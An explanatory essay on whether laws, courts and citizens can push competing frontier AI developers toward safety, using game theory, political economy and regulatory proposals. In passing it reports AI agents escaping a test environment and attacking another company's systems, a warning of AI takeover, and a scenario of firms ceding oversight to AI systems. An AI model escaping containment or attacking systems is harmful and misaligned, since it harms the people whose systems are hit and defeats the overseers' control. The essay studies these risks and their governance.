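# Can democracy steer competing AI developers toward safety?

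## Competing AI developers and the meaning of democratic steering

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Only a handful exist. They sell similar products to similar customers, and several of their chief executives describe the technology as dangerous. Any of them could make its models safer by spending more time and money on them, but would fall behind its rivals if they did not do the same. Political scientists, economists and the companies themselves disagree about whether the public can change this incentive, and through which institutions.

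### Who competes, and for what

In late 2026 the competing American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the five companies that International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026) lists: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which merged with SpaceX earlier in the year. Chinese developers such as Moonshot trail them by six to seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). Whether or not that counts as "near" the frontier, the Chinese companies matter because American firms and officials point to them whenever someone proposes slowing down.

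These rivals also have financial and commercial ties. Google owns about 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon about 14.7%, while Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner but competes with it for corporate buyers. Anthropic rents its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and warned investors that such suppliers could favour their own AI products, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reported.

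Customers move quickly between AI products. Among American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards, about 20% paid for Claude at the start of 2026 and 44.8% by November, when 40.6% paid for ChatGPT, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Ramp's clients lean towards technology firms, so these levels do not hold for the whole economy. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026) offers stronger evidence, reporting that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic alone delayed every release by six months, it would have to rely on products that now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

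Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Since late 2025 it has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, and it owes that money whether or not its next model is ready. Staff are scarcer than money, and a reputation for safety helps to recruit them. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for that reputation and later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

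Developers with more capable models attract more customers and investors, whose money buys more computing power, and the models now do part of the research on their successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to automate that research and an admission that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

### What safety costs

Safety behaviour means whatever a developer does to limit harm from its models, including testing, safeguards, delay, disclosure, outside access and spending on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual practices. Developers run evaluations, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses. They release models in stages, vet users, monitor use and report incidents. They also write frontier safety frameworks, which describe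 the tests and precautions they intend to adopt as models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025).

Writing down an intention costs a company almost nothing, and a round of tests costs little next to a training run. The main expense comes when a bad result obliges the company to act. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) noted that Anthropic had told investors it might have to withdraw or retrain models already on sale "at significant expense".

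An AI company can delay in two ways. It can finish a model and hold it back for testing, which means losing sales while its capabilities keep growing internally. Or it can slow the research itself, which means giving up its lead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate the second kind with an imaginary company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 66% to 20%.

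OpenAI has slowed its own development at least once after a safety incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The stop was short, and OpenAI had launched Astra by late October.

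Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reported that Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI.

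In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety because its rivals may do so, even if nobody wants the result. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defined the AI race as pressure to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest".

Competition can also push firms toward safety. In a race to the top, firms copy a rival's safety practice because staff, customers or the press reward it. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access), OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. But a promise is easy to make, so this is weak evidence about whether firms would copy a more demanding safety practice.

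### Why a firm does not bear the whole cost of an accident

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the deal that caused it. Suppose a rushed release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. If the developer could lose at most $20 billion, because it has no more to lose or because courts can trace no more of the harm to it, its own expected loss is only $0.2 billion. A few months of extra testing that removed the risk for $0.5 billion would be worthwhile for society, but the firm would spend more on it than it could expect to save. If the firm stood to lose $60 billion, its expected loss would be $0.6 billion, and it would save money by doing the testing.

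Insurance normally narrows such gaps because insurers charge careless clients more, but Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reported. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company listed the harm AI could do to its shareholders and left out the harm it could do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so the complaint is really about the lack of an equivalent document for the public. Most of Chakravorti's own cases, such as a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, are not Anthropic's doing, but they show that members of the public bear the harm when a system fails.

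An accident at one AI company can also harm its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation against all of them. A careful firm therefore pays for its own precautions but still bears part of the risk that careless rivals create.

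Experts see the same mismatch between who is responsible for AI risks and who is exposed to them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts held developers and governance bodies most responsible for AI risks, and judged users and the general public most exposed. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are averaged opinions, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

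### Two games

Game theory can help identify what would make a firm choose to be careful. In a simple example, two developers each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one developer, and higher is better.

| This firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | Fast | 0 | 0 |
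| Fast | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast. Both firms therefore go fast and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. Trust does not help, because a firm that was certain its rival would be careful would still go fast to earn 4.

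A penalty does help if its expected value exceeds 1, because going fast gains a developer exactly 1 whether its rival is careful or fast. With an expected penalty of 1.5, care is the better choice in both cases, earning 3 rather than 2.5 against a careful rival and 0 rather than −0.5 against a fast one. If an enforcer catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.

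The stag hunt changes only what a firm gets for racing alone, which is now 2, perhaps because an accident would ruin the leader too. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the rival being careful. Being careful gives the firm 3*q* on average, while racing gives it 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Being careful is better when 3*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which happens when *q* is above one half.

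A firm in this position will be careful, even without the threat of a penalty, if it has good reason to think its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Inspections that both sides trust could provide that reason. Penalties would also work, and even a small one helps, since an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the required confidence from 50% to 25%. But penalties require an enforcer with power over every player, and no such enforcer exists for American and Chinese companies.

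Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, both between companies and between Washington and Beijing, because a shared slowdown is worth more to each player than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. Some of the companies' statements fit this view. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's position to be that it will slow down with the industry but not alone, as a player in a stag hunt would. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Musk, as supporters of a slowdown.

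Such statements can't show which kind of player a developer is, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too. That player also prefers 3 each to 1 each and would like its rivals to slow down. The two kinds of player differ only in what they do once they are confident that the others are being careful, and no frontier developer has yet been in that position. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely whatever their leaders say.

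The answer depends on the value of a lone lead, *v*, which is 4 in the dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. As long as *v* is below 3, a firm does better by taking care when *q*, the probability that its rival will also take care, exceeds 1/(4 − *v*). If *v* is 2.5, the firm must be 67% sure that its rival will take care, and if *v* is 3, no amount of confidence is enough. Externalities raise *v*, because a firm that expects others to bear the harm from its accidents mostly considers what it would gain by leading. If AI can speed up AI research, a small lead may grow into a large one, which raises *v* further. Fear of a disaster that would harm everyone, including the leader, lowers *v*.

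The number of players also matters. In Rousseau's parable, which gives the game its name, a single hunter who chases a hare lets the stag escape. If one racer is enough to undermine restraint, a developer with five rivals must believe that all five will hold back. For that to be more likely than not, each rival, judged independently, must be about 87% likely to do so. One company that values a lone lead above 3 can therefore lead five that do not to race too, and assuring that company that the others will hold back does not help. Models that add users, the media and regulators as players change these thresholds but keep the same distinction.

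### What counts as democratic steering

Democratic steering occurs when the public, or institutions that answer to it, cause developers to change their safety behaviour. Identifying it requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without that influence. For example, if Anthropic admits outside evaluators, this counts as steering if it does so because a legislature requires it or because it expects a legislature to require it, but not if it does so because it wants to.

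People often use "democratising AI" to mean letting more people use or build it, which is different from steering it democratically. Access did widen in 2026. Prices fell sharply, and in August freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers. But wider access doesn't oblige anyone to test a model for longer, and it may make restraint harder by giving a cautious company more competitors to worry about.

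Consultation counts as steering only if the answers change what the company does. A company may ask thousands of people what they want, publish the answers and carry on as before. Change is more likely when the process is binding, meaning that the decision-maker must follow the result, than when it is merely advisory. An advisory process can still influence the decision if ignoring the result would be embarrassing enough.

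Legislation and courts are the most familiar channel for democratic steering and the best suited to imposing penalties. They can also push developers to move faster. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the consumers' subscriptions. Deliberative bodies, such as citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery, are a second channel, and consultations that companies run themselves are a third.

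Ordinary people have limited influence over AI developers as customers. According to Ramp, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's. A boycott by individual subscribers would barely affect that revenue. A government that buys AI for its own departments has more leverage and is accountable to voters.

Selling shares to the public does not put a company under public control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement in which anyone may buy ordinary shares, but a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct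 affects. These arrangements may well make the company more careful, but voters choose neither the founders nor the trustees. Ownership becomes a means of democratic steering when a state, or another body that answers to citizens, holds the votes.

There are four competing views on whether any of these channels can work. The most pessimistic is that markets escape democratic control, because governments depend on business investment and so hesitate to impose rules that might drive it away, even when nobody lobbies them. People who trust the law answer that governments write the rules that markets run on, and that liability, inspection and penalties can make caution more profitable than carelessness. Advocates of deliberation want citizens to set the limits, because they think companies and governments both have too much at stake in the race to judge it fairly. Some of the developers' leaders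 hold that the companies must restrain themselves, by agreement where possible, because they see the dangers first and can act before a legislature does.

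## The case that markets escape democratic control

Hardly anyone defends the whole pessimistic view. Political scientists, a legal theorist, AI researchers and the head of an AI company have each supplied a part of it, and several of them think democratic control is still possible. Some of their arguments, if correct, would show that control cannot work, while others show only that it is expensive, slow or getting harder.

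### Reforms that punish the reformer

In "The Market as Prison" (1982, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagines designing a political system that resists change. A very effective design would punish every attempt at reform without anyone having to decide on the punishment. Lindblom thinks market societies already work this way.

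In market economies, business people organise work, investment and production, which matter as much as anything officials do. A government can't order a company to build a factory, so it has to make building one worthwhile. If a new tax or pollution rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less and people lose their jobs. Voters then blame the government and vote it out. This can happen without any conspiracy or even lobbying. A manager who postpones an expansion because a rule is coming is only being prudent, but the government suffers as much as if the manager had meant to punish it. Business has this influence because governments depend on its investment, and political scientists call it structural power.

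A chemical plant in Lindblom's town released fumes that smelled bad and irritated people's eyes, but the town and the state hesitated to stop it because the plant might move elsewhere. A state that wants stricter AI testing but also hopes to attract data centres is in a similar position.

Public ownership might not remove the problem. According to Ferguson and Rogers, Lindblom expected markets to punish reform even where the state owned the companies, though perhaps less severely.

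The political economist Susan Strange argued that states once mastered markets but that markets now master governments "on many crucial issues" (quoted in Reis 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*). She blamed privatisation, the movement of factories abroad and corporate tax avoidance, which technological know-how helped to speed up. Reis adds that governments often want their companies to be powerful. The United States, for example, preferred to privatise the internet and use it for influence abroad rather than regulate it jointly with other states. A government that relies on its AI companies in a rivalry with China has a similar motive to avoid regulating them.

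Strange herself used "structural power" more broadly, to mean the ability to shape the framework in which others act. Herrera (2026) applies this to AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, arguing that whoever controls the finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and standards can set the terms on which everyone else gets the technology. Companies have this kind of power, but so does a government that decides where advanced chips may go.

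Lindblom's claim is milder than his title, since he writes that markets repress change but do not wholly stop it. Businesses learn to live with some reforms, and governments soften others with tax benefits or loan guarantees. Companies also exaggerate the harm regulation does to them. Chrysler blamed environmental rules for most of its financial trouble, which Lindblom thought was almost certainly false. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) points out that carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, big banks and drugmakers all have to follow safety rules. These industries invest heavily and employ many people, so a government's dependence on investment can't by itself prevent safety rules.

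The mechanism may also be weaker for AI than for chemicals or cars. It works mainly through unemployment, and Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may itself destroy many jobs permanently. If so, a rule that slowed AI would eliminate some jobs, for instance in building data centres, but protect others, and voters might not punish the officials who passed it.

Lindblom also thought that some ideas, such as public scrutiny of corporate decisions, would disturb business so much that it was hard to imagine them on the legislative agenda. Kornbluh lists several proposals at least as disturbing to business, including one in Congress to ban AI systems from improving themselves. Proposing a law is much easier than passing it, but structural power has not kept these proposals off the agenda.

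### When taxes do and do not frighten investors

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used mathematical models to find out how far this dependence goes. *General Introduction*, by Frieden and Przeworski, describes one of their models of workers and owners. A single union covering all workers chooses labour's share of output, knowing how firms will react. Identical competing firms then decide how much to invest. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits.

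On these assumptions, a bigger share for labour now means less investment and therefore less to share later. If workers are patient enough and investment is productive enough, their union does best by limiting its wage demands. Przeworski and Wallerstein extended the argument to governments that represent labour, which have a similar reason to restrain taxes and let owners keep a substantial part of their income. So far, this supports Lindblom.

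The theory of structural dependence holds that every government under capitalism must protect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined this theory directly in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place. Almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is then compatible with continued private investment.

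A tax can take a lot from owners without discouraging them from investing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner can invest $100 and get $110 back a year later, and won't invest for a return below 8%.

- With no tax, the return is 10%, so the owner invests.
- With a 50% tax on the $10 gain, the return falls to 5%, so the owner doesn't.
- Now suppose the government taxes all the money that the business brings in at 50%, but lets the owner deduct new investment in full. Investing $100 cuts this year's tax bill by $50, so it really costs the owner $50. Next year's $110 leaves $55 after tax. The return is 10% again, and the owner invests.

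In the last case, the government takes half of what the owner would otherwise have spent on consumption, and the investment is as attractive as it was with no tax.

But if the legislature announces this tax now and starts it next year, an owner who invests today spends the full $100, gets no deduction, and keeps only $55 of the $110. That is a 45% loss, so the owner waits. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that, in general, policies that redistribute income without reducing investment once they are in force do reduce it while firms are expecting them. Governments may therefore depend on investors before such a policy takes effect, even if not afterwards.

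Safety rules differ from taxes because they often delay a developer as well as costing it money. The government can refund the cost of a compulsory test, much as it attached tax benefits to the environmental rules of Lindblom's day, but it can't give back the six months the test might take. However, much of what a developer loses by waiting is its lead over rivals, and it loses less of that lead if the rule delays them too.

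A developer that expects compulsory testing next year has a reason to rush its model out this year. The main danger of a long gap between announcing an AI rule and enforcing it may therefore be hasty releases rather than a fall in investment.

### Why willing executives keep racing

Lindblom describes how companies constrain governments. Companies also constrain each other, even when their executives would like to slow down. Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

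*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this pressure will grow. AI systems will eventually make many business decisions faster and better than people do. A company that insists on close human oversight will then be at a disadvantage, possibly a fatal one, against companies that let their AI systems work without it. Executives who resist reducing oversight will eventually be replaced by others who are willing to do so.

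Investors don't seem to push developers hard toward safety. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and that it could still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Employees have sometimes pushed harder. In 2018 Google's staff pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. Reis thinks AI engineers could do more of this because they are scarce and hard to replace, but also reports signs that they have resisted less in recent years. Pressure from staff also binds only their own employer, so it doesn't ease the competition between developers.

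All this is good evidence that a company can't safely slow down alone, but much weaker evidence that democracy can't slow the companies down. It may even suggest that democracy can. If each executive would accept a delay that applied to everyone, a law could give them all the delay that none of them can get alone.

Competition makes democratic control harder within one country, but defeats it only if no government can bind all the competitors, or if governments are competing too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Reis quotes it, warned that competitive pressure may lead governments as well as companies to make risk management a lower priority. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep their people in charge,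 the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

### Years for a law, months for a model

Amodei compares democratic government to Treebeard, the wise, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits want him to save his forest from an army already cutting it down. Amodei writes that within four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a single law.

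Amodei thinks legislators are slow for understandable reasons. Governments have grave powers, so they are usually right not to use them hastily. It is also hard to write rules for a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do, and by the time people know, the harm may be hard to control. Amodei says this is why Anthropic first supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. That position also suited a company with products to sell, but he now wants much stronger rules. He proposes compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with a government power to block or reverse a release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation.

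Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, agrees that the usual process is too slow and thinks the agencies are part of the problem. Congress has tended to pass vague laws and leave independent experts to interpret them. That process was already slow, and regulated industries had gained too much influence over the agencies. The Supreme Court has since let the President fire the heads of most such agencies at will and told judges to stop deferring to their readings of the law.

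The speed argument is strongest against laws that specify technical details. If a law takes three years to pass and developers replace their main models every six months, they will go through six generations of models in that time, and any test legislators wrote into the first draft will probably be useless. A law that forbids release until an independent tester approves the model stays useful much longer, since the tester can change the tests without going back to Congress.

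Following the same logic, Kornbluh wants Congress to write clear duties for companies into the law itself, give technical experts a firm deadline for writing the standards, and include default rules that take effect if the experts miss it. Congress has done this before, for hazardous waste. A strict default would also give companies that normally gain from delay a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

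Deadlines don't supply staff or expertise, though. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. That gap is a funding choice that a legislature could change in one budget.

Slow lawmaking rules out democratic control only if something irreversible happens first. Some people close to the technology think it might. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, a law that takes two years to pass could come too late however well Congress writes it, though it would have time to work if the dangerous period is five or ten years away. The speed argument therefore depends more on a forecast about AI than on any fact about democracy.

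### Votes that leave ownership alone

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, makes the boldest argument, that existing law and politics cannot control advanced AI at all.

Veitch describes two stages. In the first, companies use the law to make money from risky technology. For example, they train their models on text and pictures collected from the internet and say that this is lawful. Copyright holders disagree, and a court can decide who is right. In the second stage, AI systems start to act with some independence from the people who built them. Veitch calls their power "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal. He argues that applying the law to an AI agent would be futile because it is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could examine and doesn't fear punishment.

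Veitch calls the belief that democratic oversight will control AI the "democracy fallacy". He argues that voting doesn't help because democracies deliberately keep economic power out of voters' reach. He takes this from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that the American Constitution gave private property the highest possible protection and left voters "powerless against owners". Veitch expects dictatorships to fail too, since they can't frighten an AI agent either.

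The comparison with a horse suggests an answer, since courts make owners pay for the damage their horses cause. Aviation law likewise regulates manufacturers and airlines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody needed to punish the agents, because OpenAI could halt its own training, and a court or regulator with the right powers could have ordered it to.

Veitch is more convincing about systems that have no identifiable operator. He cites work on AI agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records kept on many computers and controlled by no single party. Such agents can hold money and buy their own computing power, and a plaintiff would struggle to find anyone to sue. But a developer's most advanced models run in data centres, whose owners and locations can be traced.

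Veitch's claim about democracy has a similar gap. He argues that law can protect arbitrary power for centuries, using the example of English law, which let a husband rape his wife with impunity until the 1990s. But the end of that impunity also shows that law can stop protecting such power. Veitch accepts this but replies that controlling AI in the same way would mean giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property and legal personality. It's hard to see why, since aircraft makers still own their factories even though they can't sell an unapproved airliner.

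The rest of the argument is still important. Voters in rich democracies have not prevented great inequalities of wealth, and elections don't decide who owns an AI company or sits on its board. This gives owners a large and lasting advantage in any political fight, but it doesn't put them beyond democratic control. If Veitch were right that dictatorships can't control AI either, the problem would lie in the technology rather than in the relation between markets and democracy.

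### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments pay attention to ordinary people partly because of elections, but that the state's need for its citizens may matter more. Citizens have always done the work, paid the taxes, staffed government offices and fought the wars, and a state that treats them too badly loses all of this. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights.

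If AI systems do most of the work, governments need their citizens less. Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons replace people who might refuse orders. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores the result has less to lose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can neglect their citizens because they hardly tax them.

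Sharing out the wealth doesn't fully solve the problem. People who live on state payments funded by AI profits lose their economic leverage over the state, and the state gains leverage over them. Using AI to speed up government has a similar drawback. It could help officials write and apply rules quickly enough to keep up with developers, but it would also leave people with less to do in government and less understanding of it.

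This would also increase AI companies' structural power. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few of these companies has more reason than Lindblom's town to avoid upsetting them, and its voters have less to bargain with.

Still, groups that contribute little labour can keep a lot of political influence. Retired people work less, pay less tax on wages and don't serve in the army, but governments listen to them because they vote. Norway had elections long before it found oil, and it kept them afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers expect to grow old themselves and that Norway still relies on human workers, officials and soldiers. No country has yet lost all of these supports for its citizens' influence at once, so the examples of oil states and pensioners can't show what would happen if one did.

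They write that it is currently possible to intervene to prevent the loss of control, but they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process and regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. If they are right about the trend, citizens have more power to set rules for developers now than they will have later.

### What would count against the pessimists

Lindblom expected some reforms to pass, so a single AI law wouldn't refute him, especially one that only requires companies to publish documents they already have. A stronger test would be a rule that developers opposed and that seriously burdened them, such as a power to keep a finished model off the market for several months. If a government enforced such a rule, companies continued to invest, and the politicians responsible kept their seats, structural power would look much weaker than Lindblom believed. He would look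 right if investment fell as soon as the government announced the rule and the government then withdrew it.

Researchers would also have to separate the effects of structural power from those of lobbying and donations, because either can make a government reluctant to regulate. They could compare states where developers plan to build data centres with similar states where they don't. If lobbying is equally heavy in both groups but only the first drops its safety bills, fear of losing investment is the likelier cause.

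Different evidence would count against each of the other arguments. The claim that competition leaves executives no choice would be weaker if a company held back a leading model for six months and kept its customers. The claim that government is too slow would be weaker if an agency found a new danger in one generation of models and changed its tests in time for the next. Veitch's claim of impossibility would fail if a regulator ordered a company to shut down a harmful autonomous system and the harm stopped.

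The theory of gradual disempowerment would take longest to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. If governments came to rely much less on wage taxes and voters still won rules that AI companies disliked, elections would matter more than the theory predicts.

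## The case that law can redirect competition

Suppose two developers finish a model in January. If one spends six months testing while the other starts selling, the second has half a year alone in the market. If a law makes both test until July, customers choose between the two models in July much as they would have in January. Both companies lose six months of sales, but neither falls behind the other by testing.

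This common-floor argument is the main reason to think that law can achieve what one careful company can't. The companies would still compete on price and quality, but they would also compete on how quickly they could test for safety. A developer that learned to run equally good tests in three months would reach the market first, so better safety research would make money.

Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that voluntary standards bind only the companies that accept them, and that only a government can set a baseline for everyone. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a plan for putting citizens in charge of AI, goes further and calls common rules the only way out of the race to the bottom. That is too strong, because if the race is a stag hunt, developers could also escape it by coming to trust each other. But a rule with a large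 enough penalty works even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where trust doesn't solve the problem.

The argument also explains why AI executives might ask for regulation. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that would lose badly by slowing alone may lose little if its competitors slow too. Cynics say the executives want strict rules because such rules protect the companies already in the lead, an accusation that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted as soon as Amodei proposed them. An executive could easily have both motives.

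A legal minimum makes companies more careful only if it requires more than they already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws are still of some use because they can stop a company from abandoning a precaution when competition gets harder, but they don't require new ones.

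### Permission before release

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat that it had tested only for flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then made drugmakers submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the same approach, called approval regulation, for AI. Under it, a firm can't sell a product, and sometimes can't even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments.

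The design follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A company applies for permission before it trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. It describes the model, forecasts how the model's capabilities will grow and shows the regulator its own security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A model that passes gets a deployment card, which states how the company may release the model and which precautions the company must maintain.

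Normally, a regulator that suspects a product is dangerous has to prove it while the product is on sale, so the company has some reason not to look too hard for problems. If the company needs approval before it can sell the product, every week of doubt costs it money, so it wants good evidence quickly.

Amodei also takes aviation as his starting point. The June 2026 proposal would require outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) details the rules, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. If the evaluator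 found a significant risk of catastrophe, or had too little time or access to judge, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

The enforcement scheme that Anthropic describes most fully is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. Under this scheme, a model could go on sale first, and the agency would have to act afterwards, perhaps only by going to court. Anthropic offers the scheme as one option among several and says it wants to prevent overbroad or arbitrary use of the agency's power.

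On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, because it thought people might get round the safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the government never gave detailed written support for its position. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The American government can evidently take a leading model off the market almost overnight, but it had no published standard for deciding when to do so.

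In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The 1938 drug law similarly gave officials 60 days to object. Congress extended that to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects. Automatic release protects companies from a slow agency, but it also gives anyone who wants weak oversight a reason to keep the agency understaffed.

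*Certified Safe* predicts problems with the tests, since nobody yet has a complete list of what a safe model must do or reliable experiments for every item. It also warns that companies may use unapproved models internally. This matters a great deal for the race, because a rule that applies only to sales would delay companies' revenue without slowing their research. A developer could obey a six-month ban on selling a model while using it to build the next one.

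The aviation record is less reassuring than it looks. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to its publication in 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, after the FAA had certified the design.

Requiring approval can also keep small companies out. If an assessment costs $20 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4% of that revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 40%. Most proposals therefore exempt smaller developers. But Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and an exempt company could then build one.

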